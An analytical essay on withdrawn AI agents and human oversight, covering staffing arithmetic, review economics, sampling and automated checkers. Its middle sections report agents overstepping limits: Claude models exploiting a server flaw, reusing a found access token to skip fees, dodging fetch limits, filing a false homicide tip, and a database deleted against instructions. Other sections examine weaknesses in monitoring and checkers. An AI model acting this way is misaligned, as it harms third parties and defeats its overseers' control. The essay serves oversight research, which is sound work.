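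The most common use of these cases is to treat the error rates of 2019 to 2024 as a forecast, and this objection shows why that is a mistake. The objection is weaker on maintenance, because rapid improvement keeps breaking the agents that companies have already built. It also doesn't apply to the causes of withdrawal that had little to do with how capable the machine was.

Walmart's shelf scanners became unnecessary even though they seem to have worked. An agent that works perfectly can also be unnecessary if a simple rule in ordinary software would do the same job. Only 39% of the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or with people, and another 26% said there was no meaningful comparison. Among those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but the survey covers people with an agent in use, so it mostly leaves out companies that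 compared the two and chose the software.

Better models don't change a supplier's incentives either. A company with excellent software would have the same reason as Presto to choose a flattering measure. Better models also don't settle who is responsible for a mistake. Cruise had a software fix long before it finished accounting for what it had told regulators. A company that lets an agent issue refunds has to decide who pays when one goes to the wrong person, even if a lower error rate makes that less frequent.

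### Agents that exceed their task

Most of the withdrawn systems failed by doing their job badly, because they could do little else. The Starbucks app could return a wrong number, and Taco Bell's software could at worst accept an order for 18,000 cups of water. An agent that can use a browser and run code can also take many actions that nobody asked for.

Early signs of this appeared before 2026. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes what Claude models did on real websites during tests and staff use.

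In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). In another case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Other agents used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

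Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, instead of stopping. This closely resembles a useful behaviour. An agent that tries another route after a tool fails will finish many more 20-step tasks than one that gives up, and will score higher on the reliability tests. It is plausible that training agents to get past tool failures also makes them more likely to bypass restrictions, since both block progress on a task, although Anthropic's account doesn't establish this.

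The false tip to the Philadelphia police had a different cause, because nothing was blocking the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact details blank.

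The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Taco Bell had the same problem with its pranksters. Almost any employee would have known, without being told, not to invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample text and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the police still received the message.

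The direct harm was small. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October by Anthropic's. The delay angered the police department, which called it "unacceptable".

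This error burdened a police department that had no part in the test, and it would have hurt a grieving family if a detective had followed up the tip. Like the bystanders who objected to the animal shelter's security robot, the people affected were not customers. An owner that considers only its own costs will tend to spend too little on preventing such errors.

### How common this is, and whether better models help

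Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often these incidents occur, because the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Waymo has similarly refused to say how often its cars request help. Anthropic did, however, volunteer far more about what went wrong than Cruise did.

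The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It would be a mistake to apply that rate to an agent that handles refunds, because the institute had asked for a cyberattack, deliberately connected the model to the internet, and tested it without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

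Anthropic made a similar point about earlier, more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, and Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. It also found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. The October cases weaken the reassurance somewhat, because the models got past access controls during a scientific analysis and a statistics project, which are both ordinary uses. Anthropic judges these cases much less severe.

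Unlike brittleness, this failure may get worse as models become more capable. A weaker model that could not reach the university's tool would probably have reported an error, because finding and exploiting the flaw took skill. However, the most capable models in the reliability tests followed the rules best. The two findings are compatible because the airline's agents had written policies, while no one had told Claude not to use a token it found in a public dashboard. When agents get better at following stated rules, that is good evidence that they will obey a refund limit, but much weaker evidence that they will respect limits their owners assumed without stating.

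### Anthropic's partial withdrawal

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began transferring its internal agents to more tightly contained systems. This withdrawal is partial, because Anthropic kept selling the agents to customers, and for now temporary, because it has set a condition for restarting. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

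When Anthropic tried the new monitoring on the cases in the report, it blocked every one. That is a weak test, because engineers who build a filter after an incident make sure it would have stopped that incident. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight laboratory Transluce welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

Anthropic has one advantage over most owners in the earlier cases because it has a written record of what its agents did. A transcript review that began in July uncovered most of the incidents, and by October the company was extending it to a much larger set, including its own staff's use of Claude, according to Rijo. But a record helps only if someone reads it, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the tip.

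Companies that use agents in production often restrict them from the start. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed let an agent read data but not change it, tested its changes in an isolated copy of the system, or gave it the same permissions as the employee it was helping. Such limits would make many of Anthropic's cases less likely. But matching an employee's permissions would not have stopped the false tip, because anyone can fill in that form.

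Removing an agent's access also makes it much less useful. Anthropic had deliberately connected some of its evaluations to the internet to grade Claude on real tasks. With the connection off, its tests are limited in the same way as any trial in which the owner chooses the conditions. Anthropic can learn little from them about how an agent will behave on a website that nobody thought to include.

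## What the cases suggest about human oversight of AI agents

The older withdrawals suggest four predictions about how companies will supervise agents. People will keep doing part of the work out of customers' sight. The agents' need for help will limit how many a company can run. Under pressure to save money, companies will cut review before the agents are reliable enough. Companies will also withdraw agents sooner for visible failures than for silent ones. The evidence from 2026 is weakest for the prediction about early cuts to review.

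### People behind personal agents

A personal agent runs errands for one customer, such as booking a haircut or disputing a bill. Many errands require a phone call, and several companies have had people make some of those calls.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026 and soon let it phone American businesses. Within days, Meta told employees it had added "a human agent layer", according to *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026). Muse could now hand a request to a contractor, who made the call. One tester learned only afterwards that the caller had been a person.

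Meta tested a "human concierge" for its AI agent, Muse, to get more calls completed. An employee who used Muse to call an insurance company complained that its staff "keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests and that the AI succeeded less often, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story. A better model may not prevent the hang-ups, because people who object to talking to software can hang up however well it handles the call.

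The test covered half of Meta's employees, so it doesn't show that contractors made calls for the public. Some employees objected that call-centre workers might hear private information. Another, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, read in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta then suspended the human calls but kept Muse, unlike the hotel in Sasebo, which withdrew robots. The vice-president said that starting the calls without proper disclosure was "a miss".

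InternetUA's *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент* (2026) ("People are annoyed when an AI agent calls them"), a Ukrainian version of a CNBC story from autumn 2026, reports that smaller companies also relied on people. Marissa Mayer, a former head of Yahoo who now runs the personal-agent company Dazzle AI, said that current models are good at finding firms to repair a roof but can go wrong when they book the work. One customer was using Dazzle to mend a broken window and buy a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two kinds of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task, and a person sorted it out in seconds.

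Duckbill sells this kind of help to other companies. When an agent sends it a task, Duckbill divides the task into pieces small enough for an ordinary adult to do reliably. Its recruitment page lists insurance disputes and medical billing among the tasks, and Duckbill tells applicants that its AI will have done the research before they make a call. Like the operators Bainbridge described, these workers do the tasks that the designers could not automate.

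These smaller companies are only partly comparable to Presto, which misled its investors, because none of them hid its workers from CNBC. But their customers may still not know that people do some of the work. In an example from Duckbill's *The Human API*, an agent cannot rebook a flight without a phone call, so a person at Duckbill makes the call and gets the change fee waived, and the page advertises that the user "never left the platform".

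People can do a large share of an automated service's work. Media reports estimated that people carried out about 70% of the tasks given to M, an assistant that Facebook tested a decade ago. Google acknowledged in 2019 that people placed a quarter of the calls from Duplex, its restaurant-booking service (The Verge, *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are actually placed by humans*). Duckbill advertises in *The human API for AI agents* that it can raise an agent's completion rate from 60% to 95%, which would mean that people finish 35 of every 100 tasks. These services did different work, so the figures don't show whether the human share is falling.

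Whether a company can afford this depends on how much its customers use the service. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks for ten phone calls, four of which go to a contractor. If each takes ten minutes and the contractor costs $15 an hour, the human work costs $10, or half the subscription. Better software might reduce the four calls to two and the cost to $5. But if the improvement leads the subscriber to ask for 20 calls, the cost goes back to $10.

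Grok Bot, another personal agent, calls businesses itself, which counts against the prediction. But its users are legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A careful user therefore has a reason to check what the agent agreed to, and this unpaid work does not appear in the supplier's accounts.

### How many agents one person can help

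The average number of people an owner needs on duty to help its agents is

**people = N × d ÷ T**

where N is the number of agents, d is how long each request takes to deal with, and T is the time from one request to the next. If 40 agents each ask for help every 30 minutes, for two minutes at a time, the result is

40 × 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7

so the agents occupy about 2.7 people full time. That is one person for every 15 agents, close to Cruise's one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If the agents work day and night and staff work 40 hours a week, the company needs about 11 employees.

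Three people on duty would have enough time on average to answer the agents' requests, but they would often all be busy when an agent needed one of them. If requests arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and an agent stops until somebody answers, the average wait is about 1.7 minutes with three people on duty and less than half a minute with four.

Two minutes per request is optimistic if the person first has to read what the agent has been doing. One extra minute of reading raises the requirement from 2.7 people to four. Improvements to the agent may also help less than expected. If each agent asks only once an hour, but the remaining questions are hard enough to take five minutes each, the company needs 3.3 people. An agent that works twice as fast reaches its next question in half the time, so at two minutes per question, 40 such agents need 5.3 people. They also finish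 twice as much work, so the help per task stays the same, but the company needs more staff to benefit from the extra speed.

Delivery robots need much less help than the agents in this example. Cognicept's estimate that one operator can serve 300 to 500 robots implies that each robot takes 0.2% to 0.3% of an operator's time, compared with 6.7% for each agent. The work may also be hard to sustain. The 40 agents make 80 requests an hour, so each of the three helpers must handle one about every two minutes. Bilge Mutlu, who researches how people work with robots, warned in Communications of the ACM that operators could burn out from continually switching between different types of robot. A helper who moves from a refund to a roofing appointment to an insurance claim faces the same problem.

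Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how customers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nearly a million individual actions by other agents built on the company's models. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

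One person could supervise many more agents when each turn takes longer. If every turn lasted 45 seconds and the person took 30 seconds to read the result and reply, they could keep only two or three agents busy. If every turn lasted 45 minutes and reading and replying took two minutes, they could keep about 23 busy. However, two minutes may be far too little to check 45 minutes of an agent's work.

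People also seem to check less of an agent's work on complex tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. One of its explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Companies can therefore avoid the limit on supervision by supervising less, which may partly explain the 67%. Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the finished work later, so the true figures may be higher.

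Better agents don't necessarily reduce the total time people spend with them. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Much of that time is presumably spent giving the agent new work rather than checking what it has done.

### Whether companies cut review too early

Cutting human review saves money immediately, but the resulting losses can take months to appear and may come out of another department's budget. Suppose an agent gets 3% of its outputs wrong, a review costs 80 cents, and an uncaught error costs $50. If reviewers would catch every error, each skipped review saves 80 cents but leads to an average loss of $1.50. A manager who cuts 5,000 reviews a month will report a monthly saving of $4,000, but the errors missed each month will eventually cost the company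 about $7,500.

With these costs, review is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below $0.80 ÷ $50, or 1.6%. If people check about 190 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.6%. If an error costs $800, the rate has to fall below 0.1%, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs with no errors. The owner has to start the count again when the model or the kind of task changes.

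Anthropic's data show that people use manual approval less as they gain experience with Claude Code, which asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

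Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In 32% of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The data also don't include how many mistakes went through while nobody was watching. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may consist mostly of people it suited.

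Anthropic's own use of Claude Code provides some evidence against the prediction. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these staff know the product unusually well and work at the company that makes it, so a bank's call centre might not get the same results.

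Anthropic goes further and argues that models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of a set of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, even very long Claude Code turns last less than an hour. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate would also be a bad reason to stop checking the work.

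There is good evidence that experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but little evidence on whether they do so too soon or to save money. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had given cost too much weight in customer service, and Commonwealth Bank overestimated how many staff its bot could replace, but both companies were deciding how many people to employ, not how much of the software's work to check. A company could provide a much better test by publishing its error rates from before and after it reduced review.

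### Failures that stay out of sight

Muse's human callers are an example of a visible failure. An employee saw the racist reference in a transcript and posted about it. Meta suspended the calls within about a week of announcing them to staff.

The false police tip went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it but only another 11 to announce its response.

Checking a random sample of an agent's work would probably not have caught the tip. If people review 5% of outputs, a fault must occur 20 times, on average, before they catch it. That takes about ten days for a fault that happens twice a day, but about 20 months for one that happens once a month. An error that happens only once has a 95% chance of being missed. Sampling is good for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, but finding rare and serious ones requires checks on particular actions, such as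 sending a message to a public body.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that October, METR said this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

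METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who relied on published information would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring. The risk report did disclose some lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), lists one involving unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

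METR's finding concerns the strength of the monitoring, so it doesn't show that Anthropic missed any particular failure or kept an agent running because it missed one. But weaker monitoring makes failures more likely to go unnoticed, and a company can't withdraw an agent because of a failure it doesn't know about. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside group examine material that it kept from the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment METR had already done of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed a different part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version.

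Companies do not always withdraw a system when its failures become visible. Starbucks kept its counting app for almost four months after Reuters reported the miscounts, and Taco Bell installed voice ordering in more restaurants after millions of people could have seen it fail. A visible failure forces a company to decide what to do, but it may choose to repair the system.

The comparison also leaves out silent failures that nobody has found yet. Including them would probably make the average delay for silent failures even longer. If Sinch is right that companies with mature safeguards report more rollbacks because they notice more failures, a company with no withdrawals may have either excellent agents or poor monitoring.

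### How far software can do the checking

People may not need to do most of this checking. Software can check every action an agent takes, at any hour, whereas the operators Bainbridge described lost attention after half an hour. Some checks need no AI, such as a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund larger than the original payment.

Software can also direct people to the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person had to approve only irreversible actions, and these were spread evenly over tasks of 20 steps, about one task in seven would need approval and the rest could run without waiting.

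Agents can do part of the oversight themselves by stopping when they are unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. A company also needs more people to help its agents when they ask more questions.

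An automated checker can save people most of the work of reviewing agents' actions. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are seriously wrong. If the checker catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the good actions, people have about 109 alerts a day to review. At two minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 3.6 hours, compared with 333 hours to review every action.

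However, only nine of those 109 alerts are real, and the checker misses the tenth bad action. A reviewer who sees about 11 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. The owner can reduce the false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but then it will miss more errors.

An automated checker catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent gets 3% of its outputs wrong, a checker that misses one error in ten leaves 0.3% of outputs wrong. A checker that uses the same model and misreads the refund policy in the same way might miss half the errors and leave 1.5% wrong. Comparing both programs with a person's judgement on a random sample would reveal these shared mistakes, which a test on ordinary errors would miss because the two programs agree on them.

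Somebody also has to notice when the checker stops working, and Gan and Gan's model suggests that the staff who back up a very good checker may be the least prepared when it fails. Automated checking can therefore replace much routine review, but the owner still needs people to measure how well it works and handle what it misses. METR's October review suggests that outsiders should be cautious about a company's own account of its monitoring, even when the company publishes a lot about it.

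### What a deployer could record

A company that deploys an agent could learn most of what the earlier owners lacked from a few ordinary records.

| Measure | What to record | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | The share of outputs that anyone checks or corrects, including suppliers' staff | Presto counted only interventions by restaurant crews |
| Help requests | How many per task, how long each takes and how long the agent waits | Seven robotaxi companies refused to give a senator this rate |
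| Time to detect an error | The dates when the error happened, when someone found it and when the company told the people affected | The false police tip |
| Work moved to others | Time spent by contractors, customers and other departments, and complaints from outsiders | Café staff rearranged storerooms for Starbucks' counting app |
| Ability to take over | How much work staff complete, and how accurately, with the agent switched off | Ford lost experienced engineers before anyone had recorded what they knew |

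The company should keep these records itself, even if a supplier provides the human help. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told Communications of the ACM that a company that outsources help for its robots loses direct knowledge of when the robots need it. Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots, kept this work in-house, although the reason it gave was the skill and training required. A company that sends its agent's phone calls to contractors could at least require a log of every request and the reason the agent could not finish it.

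Work that an agent shifts onto other people is the hardest to record, because those people may not report it. A company could ask a sample of employees to note for one week how long they spend checking or repairing the agent's output. It could also give outsiders an easy way to report problems, but the agent would then have to identify the company it works for. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have replied to an anonymous tip even if they had read it at once.

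Companies can agree on conditions for withdrawal more easily before launch, when managers have not yet promised savings to investors. A company might decide to suspend a refund agent immediately if it pays anyone more than the permitted limit. If a monthly sample of 500 outputs contained more than eight errors, people would go back to reviewing every output. The company would withdraw the agent if its full cost, including help and review, exceeded the cost of human staff for six months. The conditions should name someone with the authority to stop the agent and state what must be true before it starts again.

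The limit of eight errors allows for some bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would exceed it in about 7% of months, so exceeding it once is a reason to review more of the work rather than to scrap the agent. The same agent would exceed a limit of five errors in about 38% of months, and managers would soon ignore the rule.

A plan to withdraw an agent also depends on having people who can do its work. Suppose an agent handles 300 requests a day and a trained employee can handle 40. The company would need seven and a half employees to replace it. If only two remain, the backlog will grow by 220 requests a day, and managers will be under great pressure to switch a faulty agent back on. Switching the agent off for a quiet morning every few months would show the company how large its backlog would be and give staff some of the practice Bainbridge thought they needed.
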